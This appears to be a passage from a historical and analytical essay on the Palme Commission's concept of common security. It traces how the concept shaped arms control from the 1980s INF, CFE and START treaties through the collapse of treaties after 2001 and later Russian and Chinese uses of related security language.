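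Reasonable sufficiency went further than the Palme report, which had called for parity. Two armies of equal size can both be built for attack, and each may then fear that the other will strike first. The commission came close to recognizing this when it said that negotiators should begin with the most alarming weapons, but the detailed designs for defensive armies came from European researchers such as Unterseher and the Dane Anders Boserup. Reasonable sufficiency also appealed to Gorbachev for a domestic reason, the scale of military spending, which Knight puts at 15 to 25 per cent of the Soviet economy.

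### Geneva and Stockholm

Sundström and Lindh, who both worked on a 2022 successor to the Palme report, write in *Towards a New Agenda for Peace and Common Security* that common security was the guiding concept once the superpowers began disarmament talks. Some of the agreements from these years support this claim better than others.

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, before the congress speech, and jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised not to seek military superiority. The declaration publicly committed both governments to the commission's first premise and fourth principle, though it removed no weapons. Despite the close match, Reagan probably did not borrow from the commission, because he had used the same words about nuclear war in a radio address on 17 April 1982, eight days before it adopted its report.

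The Stockholm document of September 1986 had more practical effect. It bound the 35 states of the Helsinki process to stronger versions of the confidence-building measures they had accepted in 1975:

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | 25,000 troops or more | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | By voluntary invitation | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
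| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep | Everything west of the Urals |
| Inspection | None | On demand, with no right of refusal |

A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection. The other government had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. They then had 48 hours to inspect the area, on the ground or from the air. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, came to Stockholm to announce that Moscow would accept inspection on its soil. American officers made the first such inspection in August 1987, at an exercise near Minsk.

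The Stockholm agreement fits the Palme Commission's approach well, both in admitting inspectors and in the hope that early notice would give governments more time in a crisis. But the conference had other origins. France had proposed it in 1978, and the Helsinki states agreed on its mandate in 1983 after long negotiations in Madrid.

### Reykjavik

Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik in October 1986. They nearly agreed to halve their long-range forces, to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads on each side. The deal would also have removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and left each side only 100 such warheads elsewhere. Gorbachev stopped demanding that British and French missiles count in the balance. On the second afternoon the two men discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons within ten years.

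The talks failed over SDI. Gorbachev wanted to confine it to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused. Each had a case based on mutual security. Gorbachev feared that the United States could strike first from behind a shield, the danger that the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent. Reagan wanted to escape a peace that depended on threatening civilians, and he offered to share the defences so that both countries would be safe. The offer did not reassure Gorbachev because he did not believe it. He replied that the United States would not even share its dairy equipment.

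Gorbachev's defence of the ABM Treaty matched the commission's position, but the talk of abolition within ten years went far beyond the commission's gradual approach. Reykjavik produced no agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, however, the draft treaty on intermediate-range missiles that American negotiators presented in March 1987 reflected the numbers the two leaders had settled there.

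### The INF Treaty

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had again linked an agreement on the missiles in Europe to SDI, despite his congress speech. He dropped this link on 28 February 1987. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov had urged him to do so two weeks earlier at an international forum in Moscow, where Gorbachev also spoke. The United States presented a draft treaty within days, and by July Moscow had accepted in principle data exchange, observers at the destruction of missiles, and inspection of missile stocks and facilities. The negotiators also extended the ban to shorter-range missiles and agreed that neither side would keep any of these missiles in Asia or the United States.

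West Germany's own Pershing IA missiles, which carried American warheads, became a late obstacle. Moscow wanted those warheads included in the treaty, while Washington insisted that it covered only American and Soviet missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute in August by promising to scrap the Pershing IAs once the superpowers had destroyed their own missiles.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban applied whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) makes clear. Both countries had three years to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, with ranges of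 1,000 kilometres or more, and 18 months to destroy the shorter-range ones. They destroyed the following:

| Missile | Owner | Class | Number | Last destroyed |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | Intermediate | 654 | 1991 |
| SS-4 | Soviet Union | Intermediate | 149 | 1990 |
| SS-5 | Soviet Union | Intermediate | 6 | 1989 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | Intermediate | 80 | 1988 |
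| SS-12 | Soviet Union | Shorter | 718 | 1989 |
| SS-23 | Soviet Union | Shorter | 239 | 1989 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | United States | Intermediate | 443 | 1991 |
| Pershing II | United States | Intermediate | 234 | 1991 |
| Pershing IA | United States | Shorter | 169 | 1989 |

The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 (Atomic Archive, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). Crews destroyed most of the missiles either by exploding them unarmed and burning their stages or by cutting them in half and severing the wings and tails, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty let each country remove and keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems, so it eliminated a means of delivery but not the nuclear explosives.

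Verification began with data. Each government declared how many missiles and launchers it had, where they were and what they looked like, and it updated the figures every six months. Satellites could check part of this. Inspectors checked the rest in five ways:

1. **Baseline inspections**, 30 to 90 days after the treaty entered into force, compared the declared numbers with the missiles actually at each site.
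2. **Elimination inspections** let the other side watch the destruction.
3. **Close-out inspections** confirmed that a base or factory had stopped all work on banned missiles.
4. **Short-notice inspections** checked that none had returned to a declared site. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five.
5. **Portal monitoring** kept inspectors permanently outside one former missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

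The last measure was necessary at Votkinsk because the factory there had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Satellite images could not show which missile was inside a closed canister on a railway wagon. According to the Federation of American Scientists, resident teams of up to 30 inspectors checked vehicles leaving each plant from July 1988. At Votkinsk they measured and X-rayed canisters, and they could have a small number opened each year. For mobile SS-25s already at their bases, the Soviet Union agreed to open the shelter roofs on request so that American satellites could photograph the inside.

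Inspectors had no right to search undeclared places. The United States had asked for inspections almost anywhere at short notice, but it dropped the demand in 1987 because American agencies and companies realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to their own secret sites. A total ban made the lack of such inspections easier to accept, because a single banned missile seen anywhere would prove a violation, and neither side could test such missiles in secret.

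The Palme Commission had asked for parity at a level low enough for NATO to forgo its new missiles. NATO began deploying them in 1983, but the INF Treaty later went beyond the recommendation by abolishing two classes of missile worldwide. The commission did not originate this zero option, which Risse traces to Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and the SPD in 1979 and which Reagan made his negotiating position in 1981. The treaty's inspections followed the commission's rule that deeper cuts need more detailed checks, though they were more intrusive than anything the commission had described.

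### The cuts of December 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, whatever NATO did. It would also withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and disband six tank divisions stationed there. It would withdraw assault landing and river-crossing units as well, and give the remaining forces a defensive structure.

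The choice of units mattered as much as the total. Bridging equipment is much more useful for invasion than for defense, so the withdrawal was better evidence of Soviet intentions than another declaration would have been. Holloway regards the speech as the event that finally broke down Western suspicion, though it took some time to do so. Knight notes that six days before the speech, a CIA assessment had predicted bold and perhaps unilateral Soviet moves and had treated them as a challenge to the West.

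These cuts served the commission's aims but departed from its method of negotiated limits. Unterseher had instead recommended one-sided reductions that invited the other side to respond in kind. NATO and Warsaw Pact negotiators in Vienna had failed for 15 years to agree on troop numbers, which made his approach attractive to Gorbachev, who wanted to move quickly.

### Conventional forces in Europe

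The two alliances abandoned the old Vienna talks in early 1989 and opened new ones in March. This time they counted weapons instead of men, which avoided the argument that had paralysed their predecessors. In November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It set equal ceilings for each alliance between the Atlantic and the Urals:

| Weapon | Ceiling for each alliance |
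|---|---:|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

The treaty limited the weapons best suited to a surprise attack. Because the Warsaw Pact had more of them, equal ceilings required larger cuts from its members. The "sufficiency rule" prevented any one country from holding more than about two thirds of its alliance's tanks. The parties exchanged detailed data and accepted inspections, as under the INF Treaty.

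The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe came closer to a Palme recommendation than any of the other agreements. The commission had wanted equal ceilings at lower levels in Central Europe within five years. The treaty took eight and covered a much larger area. It came too late to stabilise the confrontation it was meant for, since Germany had already reunited and the Warsaw Pact dissolved the following July. Before signing, the Soviet Union had also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. The move was legal, but it revived Western doubts about the Soviet military's good faith.

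### START and the battlefield weapons

President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in Moscow on 31 July 1991. It adopted the Reykjavik ceilings of 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads on each side. Under its counting rules, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as a single warhead, however many bombs it carried, so both countries could keep more than 6,000 weapons. A separate limit halved the Soviet force of very large SS-18 missiles, which the Americans feared most because they might destroy American missiles in their silos. START also kept the resident inspectors at Votkinsk, who now counted mobile long-range missiles.

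The commission had asked for large cuts beyond SALT II and for limits on the quality of weapons. START provided both, several years later than the commission had hoped. But the two governments had their own reasons for pursuing such cuts. Reagan proposed deep reductions in May 1982, before the report could have influenced him.

The commission's most disputed proposal, the zone without battlefield nuclear weapons, never became a treaty. In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow had raised fears about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied a week later that the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads. These promises were close to what Arbatov had wanted when he dissented from the zone proposal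 in 1982, but they were not legally binding, and neither government gave the other any right to check that they were kept.

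## How much did the idea matter in ending the Cold War?

Between 1986 and 1991 the Soviet Union did much of what the Palme Commission had recommended, but this does not prove that the commission's idea caused the change. Scholars have variously attributed the change to transnational networks of experts, Soviet economic decline, and US policy under Ronald Reagan.

### Three explanations

Risse makes the case for the networks in his 1994 article "Ideas do not float freely". He accepts that economic trouble gave Moscow a reason to change course, but argues that it did not determine the new course. Soviet leaders could have borrowed any of several Western approaches to security. Reagan's first administration believed in "peace through strength", NATO had combined deterrence with détente since 1967, and European social democrats favoured common security. Gorbachev had few firm views on foreign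 policy when he took office. Risse argues that Gorbachev chose common security because Soviet experts who knew Western social democrats and peace researchers presented it to him. Evangelista makes a related argument about activist scientists and doctors from the 1950s to the mid-1990s. If Risse and Evangelista are right, Soviet policy should contain details that came from these networks, and it should have changed once their members could reach the leadership.

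Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argued that economic decline left Soviet leaders little choice. The Soviet economy peaked at 57 per cent of the size of the American one in 1970, according to a CIA estimate that many economists consider too generous. In the early 1980s the armed forces took 15 to 20 per cent of national output, at least four times the American share. Subsidies to Eastern Europe were rising too. Western companies had begun to share the cost of new technology across borders, but the Soviet Union took no part. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, compared with almost 8.7 million in the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that Soviet officials changed their minds, but attribute this largely to these pressures. If they are right, concessions should have grown as the economy worsened, and even officials who disliked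 new thinking should have accepted them.

Some writers who credit Reagan believe that his arms build-up forced Moscow to give in, while others emphasise that he became more conciliatory before Gorbachev took power. *Qui sont les « vainqueurs » de la guerre froide ?* (DesRoches, 2000) reviews Evangelista's book alongside Joseph Shattan's *Architects of Victory*, which counts Reagan among six heroes of the Cold War, and Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal*. Fischer dates Reagan's change of approach to January 1984, some 15 months before Gorbachev became general secretary. Soviet policy should have softened under pressure if the build-up was decisive, or after Reagan became more conciliatory if that change was decisive.

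### The timing of Soviet moves

Soviet growth had been slowing since about 1960 and fell sharply from the mid-1970s, but Gorbachev at first acted as if he could reverse the slowdown. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, his five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 raised military spending. He also approved escalating the war in Afghanistan and agreed to send more arms to allies in the Third World. His foreign policy became radical only in 1988, when his plan to accelerate the economy had clearly failed. The table shows their budget figures beside the main Soviet moves.

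| Year | Budget deficit (% of GDP) | Internal debt (% of GDP) | Soviet move |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1986 | 2.4 | 20 | Accepted inspections at Stockholm |
| 1987 | 6.2 | 22 | Signed the INF Treaty |
| 1988 | 8.8 | 36 | Announced a cut of 500,000 troops |
| 1989 | 11 | 43 | Let communist governments fall in Eastern Europe |
| 1990 | 14 | 55 | Signed the treaty on conventional forces |

The economic explanation fits the largest concessions well but the earlier ones less well. Gorbachev adopted the language of mutual security in February 1986, accepted inspectors that September and stopped linking the missile talks to SDI in February 1987. He did this while his military budget was rising and before the debt jumped. The financial crisis of 1988 cannot have caused these decisions, though the longer economic decline may have.

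Gorbachev was worried about that decline. On 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that another round of the arms race would be beyond Soviet capabilities and that "we will lose it". As Brooks and Wohlforth quote him, he was arguing from Soviet weakness, not from concern about American fears. In public that year, he had said that everyone must feel equally secure. He may have believed both arguments or chosen the one that suited each audience.

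Reagan's build-up at first hardened Soviet policy. Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in 1983, and under Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country between Brezhnev and Gorbachev, Moscow sped up the production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Risse adds that some new thinkers believed the build-up made their task harder, because Soviet conservatives used it to argue for more weapons. Still, Gorbachev's fear of another round of the arms race suggests that American competition influenced him later. The timing better supports an explanation based on Reagan's change of approach. After his moderate speeches of early 1984, the two countries' foreign ministers agreed in January 1985 to resume arms talks, two months before Gorbachev took office. However, the talks produced no treaty until Soviet policy changed too.

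### Unequal cuts and foreign inspectors

Under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Scrapping existing missiles saved little money, so budget pressure alone does not explain the decision. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Soviet leaders also hoped a retreat would make the Western coalition less united and less committed. That would have been a competitive reason for restraint, one that required no concern for American security.

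By the later START negotiations, the economic motive was explicit. Igor Belousov, who ran the commission in charge of the arms industry, told colleagues that the country needed the treaty "like we need bread and water". According to a Soviet ambassador's handwritten notes, Belousov would have accepted a two-to-one disadvantage, or worse. His remark is strong evidence for the economic explanation because few officials had more reason to defend military spending.

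The troop cuts of December 1988 offer the best evidence that the networks mattered. The economy gave Gorbachev a reason to send home 500,000 soldiers, but any cut of that size would have saved money, so saving money does not explain why he included equipment for an invasion in the cuts. That choice matched the ideas about defensive armies that Kokoshin and others had taken from Western researchers.

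The Politburo afterwards discussed whether to publish the true cost of defence. Gorbachev refused, because people who knew the figure would think the cuts absurdly small. He evidently cared how the cuts would look, but he could have wanted good publicity as well as, or instead of, reassuring the West.

The inspections are less useful for choosing between the explanations, because all three can account for the Soviet decision to accept them. Economic decline does not by itself lead a secretive government to admit foreign officers, but Washington insisted on verification, so a leader who wanted treaties to save money had to accept it. Western social democrats had also promoted on-site inspection in their talks with communist parties.

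Individual concessions depended more on Gorbachev himself. Many conservatives who accepted the need for some retreat still resisted giving up the Oka missile, which NATO called the SS-23. Gorbachev included it in the INF Treaty despite their objections. Economic pressure may have made a treaty attractive, but it hardly explains why he gave up this particular missile.

### The same ideas before 1985

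At the end of 1983 Soviet policy was as confrontational as ever, even though nearly all the supposed causes of its later change were in place. The Palme report had been out for more than a year, the Soviet economy had been in trouble for much longer, and the American military build-up was well under way.

The historian Mark Kramer challenged the economic explanation. Trachtenberg (2014) recounts in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that Kramer found Politburo transcripts from as early as 1980 full of worry about falling behind. Yet he thought that Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko would never have considered Gorbachev's liberalising steps. If decline alone was enough to change Soviet policy, these earlier leaders would have begun to change it.

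Brooks and Wohlforth replied that they had. Brezhnev and his successors held down the growth of military spending, and in 1981 they privately ruled out an invasion of Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule. Andropov told the Politburo on 10 December that Soviet troops would stay out even if Solidarity took control, and he mentioned the economic sanctions the West might impose. Trachtenberg goes further. He argues that Soviet leaders had understood their economic problem since the late 1960s, and suggests that it may have moderated their policy all along.

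The records on Poland show that the old Soviet leadership was willing to accept a serious loss to avoid the burden of intervening. That caution is evidence of retrenchment, meaning a reduction in burdensome commitments. Common security requires a government to try to make its adversary feel safer, and a government can stay out of an ally's crisis without trying to do that. The same leaders had deployed the SS-20 missile and invaded Afghanistan.

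Other countries have cut their commitments without adopting anything like common security. Risse points to China, which reformed its economy but kept its repressive political system. China also began cutting its army by a million soldiers in 1985, with no doctrine of mutual security. Brooks and Wohlforth compare the Soviet Union with Britain before 1914, when relative decline also led Britain to rethink its foreign policy. Yet Britain settled its disputes with several powers while racing to build more battleships than Germany, the rival it feared most. They can answer that Britain had other powers to help balance its rival, while most of the richest economies were allied against Moscow. This explains why the Soviet Union had fewer options, but as Risse notes, it could still have returned to the limited arms control of the 1970s.

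Risse attributes the delay to the structure of the Soviet state. Decisions came from the top, so experts with new ideas could achieve almost nothing until a leader wanted to hear them, but after that they could succeed quickly. Gorbachev adopted the language of common security less than four years after the Palme report appeared. Risse's explanation fits the evidence, but it also makes the choice of leader at least as important as the networks.

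### Resistance in Washington, acceptance in Bonn

In the United States, supporters of arms control could easily reach members of Congress but struggled to build a lasting majority. They helped save the ABM Treaty from SDI, with support from European allies and Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee from early 1987. They failed to get a nuclear test ban. Common security remained a minority view among Americans, most of whom saw the Soviet Union as an ideological enemy and national security as a military matter.

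Reagan's change of approach owed little to the Palme Commission. Risse attributes it to pressure from European allies and from the "freeze" campaign, a mass movement against new nuclear weapons. This pressure strengthened moderates such as Secretary of State George Shultz against hardliners such as Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. Fischer gives more credit to Reagan himself, who wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States. Reagan had recognised the security dilemma, but he could have done so without reading the Commission's report. His successor, George H. W. Bush, was slower to respond to Gorbachev, and in early 1989 his administration described its policy as "status quo plus".

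By the mid-1980s, much of West Germany's political centre had come to accept common security, a change that took about ten years. Chancellor Helmut Kohl, a Christian Democrat, avoided the Social Democrats' phrase "security partnership" but spoke of a "community of responsibility". When Gorbachev began using similar language, the West German government was the first in the West to welcome it, and later the first to give substantial sums to support his economic reforms. The idea helped give Gorbachev a friendly audience in at least one important Western country.

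Risse partly attributes the difference to German political culture, which valued compromise between opposing groups. That may be right, but the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany differed in too many ways for a comparison of the three to prove it. A simpler explanation is that Americans had less reason to try something new. A war between the blocs would probably have destroyed both Germanys first, while Americans lived an ocean away and had a growing economy.

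### What participants said

Most of the people who credited common security had something to gain from doing so. They include Gorbachev, who praised the reports to Brandt, Arbatov, who shared in any credit the commission received, and Palme's former adviser Hans Dahlgren. Dahlgren's account of what Gorbachev said after Palme's murder is believable, and it suggests that Gorbachev knew where the ideas came from. It is weaker evidence of why he adopted them, since politicians tend to be generous about a colleague who has just been killed. Even the Olof Palme International Center writes only that the commission's way of thinking "came to play a role" in later negotiations.

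People on other sides of the argument also had a stake in it. In a 2001 review of Evangelista's book, Herbert Abrams blamed "conservative mythology" for the belief that Reagan's hard line was vital. Abrams had helped found the physicians' movement whose influence the book defends.

Brooks and Wohlforth rely heavily on statements by Soviet hardliners, who had little sympathy for new thinking. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in 1991, said in 1999 that the country had lacked the power to oppose NATO and had to "reduce, reduce, reduce". Marshal Akhromeyev, who killed himself after the coup, had written that the economy could no longer support military confrontation. Brooks and Wohlforth find these statements persuasive because men who blamed Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse had good reason to claim that the old policy was affordable. But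 Yazov and Akhromeyev had also served Gorbachev and helped carry out his policy, so they had a reason to say it was unavoidable.

English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objected that Brooks and Wohlforth favoured economic causes at the expense of the new thinkers. They replied that he had misunderstood their research design. The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. By Brooks and Wohlforth's account, Evangelista agrees that scarce resources weakened opposition to Gorbachev, though he doubts that the military supported reform at the start. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that ideas may explain many of the more detailed decisions.

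More documents may narrow the dispute without ending it. Kramer, in *Ideology and the Cold War*, argued that even fully open archives could not fully prove either side right in the wider debate about power and ideology. Wohlforth, in a paper of the same title, agreed that new evidence alone never settles such debates. A Politburo record can show which arguments a leader used, but he may have chosen them to persuade his colleagues rather than because he believed them.

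### Conditions for repeating the effect

Economic decline probably made some kind of Soviet retreat likely by the late 1980s, but it does not explain why Gorbachev tried so hard to reassure the West, or why he began before the worst of the crisis. Ideas about common security and defensive armies help explain both, and the Palme report was one of several ways they reached him. The reassurance mattered a great deal, because a Soviet Union that saved some money but kept its invasion forces and refused inspection would have frightened its neighbours as much as before.

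The commission could do little by itself, which matters to anyone who hopes to repeat the effect. Palme met Brezhnev in 1981, and Soviet policy stayed the same. The idea needed a leader willing to act on it and a state with its own reasons to change course. Its supporters could not create either condition, but they could have detailed proposals and trusted contacts ready, and Gorbachev used both.

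The Soviet Union, which was falling behind, made most of the concessions, and it made the largest ones when it could no longer afford to compete. The end of the Cold War therefore gives little evidence about whether two rivals would accept common security if both believed they were winning.

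## Wider uses of the term and the loss of treaties, 1989 to 2021

The Palme Commission (1989) issued a closing statement, *A world at peace*, after its last meeting in Stockholm that April. Its members welcomed the INF Treaty and judged that verification had become a technical problem rather than a political one. They still wanted a zone without battlefield nuclear weapons between the blocs, and now suggested excluding tanks from it too. They also asked both superpowers to reaffirm the ABM Treaty. Neither would lose anything by doing so, they argued, because nobody could deploy an effective missile defence before the end of the century.

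The commission also widened the meaning of common security. In 1982 it had argued that arms spending took money from development. It now counted poverty, repression and environmental damage as sources of insecurity in themselves, and noted that economic insecurity affected many more people than military insecurity. Its members wrote that common security could therefore grow from protection against war into a vision of peace that included social justice, economic development and care for the environment.

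This wider meaning needed a different argument. In 1982 the commission was concerned with calming rivals' fears, but doing so does not protect the ozone layer, one of the new examples. Governments have to cooperate on the ozone layer because damage to it affects all of them, whether they are enemies or friends. Many appeals for cooperation on AI since 2023 also rely on a shared danger. The wider meaning was harder to apply, too. Anyone could check whether two alliances had accepted equal troop ceilings, but a government could endorse global social justice without changing its policies.

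In 1995 the Commission on Global Governance, whose co-chairman Shridath Ramphal had served with Palme, went further and asked governments to consider the security of people and the planet, not only that of states. GDRC reproduces the chapter that makes this request.

### Cooperative security

American defence specialists developed a more military version of the idea called cooperative security, an approach to preventing threats through standing agreements, transparency and institutions. In the encyclopedia entry *Cooperative Security* (2019), John Steinbruner, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, traced the phrase to the Gorbachev years, when it described the principle behind confidence-building measures. Under that principle, each side accepts the other's right to defend its territory, and both restrain their ability to attack.

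In *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* (1992), Carter, Perry and Steinbruner adapted the principle to a world without the Soviet Union. They aimed to prevent war "primarily by preventing the means for successful aggression from being assembled" (quoted in Vetschera, *Cooperative Security*). If no state could assemble an invasion force, none would need to prepare against one. They compared collective security to acute medical care and their own approach to preventive medicine.

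A larger group that included all three published a fuller plan two years later. As Carnegie Quarterly's *Cooperative Engagement* (1994) describes it, every state would accept limits on the size, equipment and operations of its forces, and would need international agreement to use them beyond its own territory. Members would report on their forces and check one another's reports. Nobody could compel a large state to comply, so the system would depend on each member seeing that the others kept the rules and that its own defence had not suffered. The rules would also have to apply to everyone, because a system that half the world considered unfair would not last.

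Cooperative security kept the Palme Commission's interest in openness and limits on armed forces but dropped much of the rest. Its advocates did not expect to eliminate all weapons. They no longer treated a war between two blocs as the main danger and gave more attention to the spread of weapons and military technology to new countries. They also assumed that members' security aims were already compatible, whereas the Palme Commission wrote for adversaries who shared little beyond a wish to survive. In the assurance game, this means starting with players who expect restraint from each other, which rivals usually do not.

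The approach had one large practical success. Steinbruner credits a project of the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, with helping to start the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. By his figures, the programme spent about $1.8 billion between 1991 and 2007, and the United States and Russia jointly deactivated about 2,500 delivery systems. But both countries kept their deterrent forces, and American weapons on alert could still threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Steinbruner thought this left confrontation as the dominant principle.

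Vetschera, an Austrian analyst, considered cooperative security vague and less new than its supporters believed. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin had already argued in 1961 that enemies must collaborate to avoid false alarms and crises from which neither can withdraw. Vetschera thought cooperative measures can prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding but cannot stop a government that has decided to attack. His example was Yugoslavia, which broke up in the worst fighting in Europe since 1945 just as European governments were making cooperative security their guiding principle. Perry himself wanted multinational forces ready to defeat an aggressor, which Vetschera pointed out was collective security under another name.

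### The lost treaties

Between 2001 and 2021 the United States and Russia abandoned or suspended four agreements that had limited their weapons or let them observe each other's forces.

| Treaty | What happened | American or NATO reasons | Russian reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM (1972) | The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002 | It wanted defences against terrorists and "rogue states", and Russia was no longer an enemy | Moscow called the withdrawal a mistake and the treaty a foundation of arms control |
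| Conventional forces in Europe (1990) | Russia suspended its participation on 12 December 2007 | Russia had kept troops in Georgia and Moldova despite promises made in 1999 | NATO members had not ratified a revised treaty, while their alliance grew |
| INF (1987) | The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 and left on 2 August | Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and China could build such missiles freely | The missile's range was under 500 kilometres, and American launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles |
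| Open Skies (1992) | The United States left on 22 November 2020 and Russia on 18 December 2021 | Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia | The remaining NATO members would not guarantee to withhold their data from Washington |

President George W. Bush considered the ABM Treaty a relic, since two countries that were no longer enemies had no need to keep their people exposed to each other's missiles. His argument held only if they did not become enemies again. Vladimir Putin said at the time that the American withdrawal did not threaten Russia. The day after it took effect, however, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences. This looks like the action-reaction process that McNamara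 had described, with a delay of 16 years, though Putin may also have wanted the weapons for other reasons.

The INF dispute exposed a gap in the treaty's verification. The right to inspect had ended in 2001, so American inspectors could not demand to see the 9M729. Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher in January 2019, but American officials stayed away because a stationary exhibit could not prove how far the missile flew. NATO governments supported the American accusation. Russia's complaint about the launchers in Romania also had some basis. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family.

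The Open Skies Treaty had allowed more than 30 countries to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It mattered most to smaller European states without their own reconnaissance satellites, which lost their flights over Russia because of a dispute between larger powers. By the end of 2021 the only treaty still limiting American and Russian nuclear forces was New START, which has since expired.

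### Indivisible security in Europe

Russia left the Open Skies Treaty one day after publishing two draft agreements that it based on indivisible security, the principle in European agreements that no state should strengthen its security at another's expense. *A Letter from Moscow* (Graef and Kühn, 2022) showed that the meaning of indivisible security changed several times, though the principle sounds like a short version of common security.

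At Helsinki in 1975, the Soviet Union wanted recognition of its power and of Europe's division, while Western governments held that indivisible security meant respect for human rights in the Eastern bloc as well. The Charter of Paris in 1990 linked the security of every state to that of all the others, and its signatories accepted democracy as the only legitimate system of government. The promise not to gain security at the expense of others was not made until 1992.

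In one paragraph of the OSCE's *Charter for European Security*, signed in Istanbul in 1999, governments made two promises. Each state was free to choose or change its security arrangements, including its alliances, and no state would strengthen its security at the expense of others. Governments repeated both promises at Astana in 2010. They did not explain in that paragraph what to do when the two conflict. If Ukraine wanted to join NATO and Russia felt threatened, Ukraine could cite the first promise and Russia the second. Governments had also agreed that no state could treat part of the region as its sphere of influence, which favours Ukraine's reading.

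Russia has used the principle to argue against NATO enlargement since the 1990s, according to PISM (2022), a Polish foreign policy institute. President Dmitry Medvedev proposed a European security treaty based on it in 2009, a year after NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) maintains that Western governments signed the declarations of Paris, Istanbul and Astana but did the opposite, and that they refused serious talks on how to offset the effects of enlargement.

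Russian officials handed the drafts to an American delegation on 15 December 2021 (The Washington Times, 2021), while tens of thousands of Russian troops were gathering near Ukraine. The first article of the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Agreement on measures to ensure the security of The Russian Federation* would have made "equal and indivisible security" a guiding principle for Russia and NATO. Some of the proposals fitted the Palme Commission's approach. Under these, both sides would have kept intermediate-range missiles out of range of each other's territory, limited exercises near their borders and set up emergency hotlines.

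The central demands, however, were that NATO admit no new members, including Ukraine, and give up all military activity in Ukraine. Countries that were already members in May 1997 would also have had to withdraw the forces they had sent since then to the 14 countries that joined later.

The American government replied that indivisible security was one of many OSCE commitments and "cannot be viewed in isolation". Graef and Kühn agreed that Russia was demanding a veto over enlargement. They also thought Western governments were avoiding the uncomfortable fact that indivisible security had become real only for members of Western organisations. NATO had even used the phrase for the alliance's own security. But Russia had contributed to its own exclusion. It lacked the economic appeal to attract its neighbours, so it tried to coerce them, which pushed them towards NATO.

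### China's versions

China adopted the language of common security in the 1990s. It proposed a "new security concept" to Asian countries in 1996, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry later described its core as mutual trust, mutual benefit, equality and coordination. The Japanese scholar Seiichiro Takagi (2003), in *China's "New Security Concept"*, found this core no different from the common and cooperative security that Western writers had discussed. But China also asked countries to abandon "Cold War thinking", a phrase Takagi took to mean seeking security through military alliances.

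Xi (2014), in *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation*, a speech at a summit in Shanghai, called for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security". Xi Jinping used "common" to mean that every country's safety counted and that none should seek absolute security at the expense of others. "Comprehensive" security included terrorism, crime, cyber attacks and natural disasters, "cooperative" security meant dialogue that began with less sensitive subjects, and "sustainable" security rested on economic development. Xi did not mention Palme, but his definition of common security is close to the commission's, and his emphasis on development resembles its 1989 statement.

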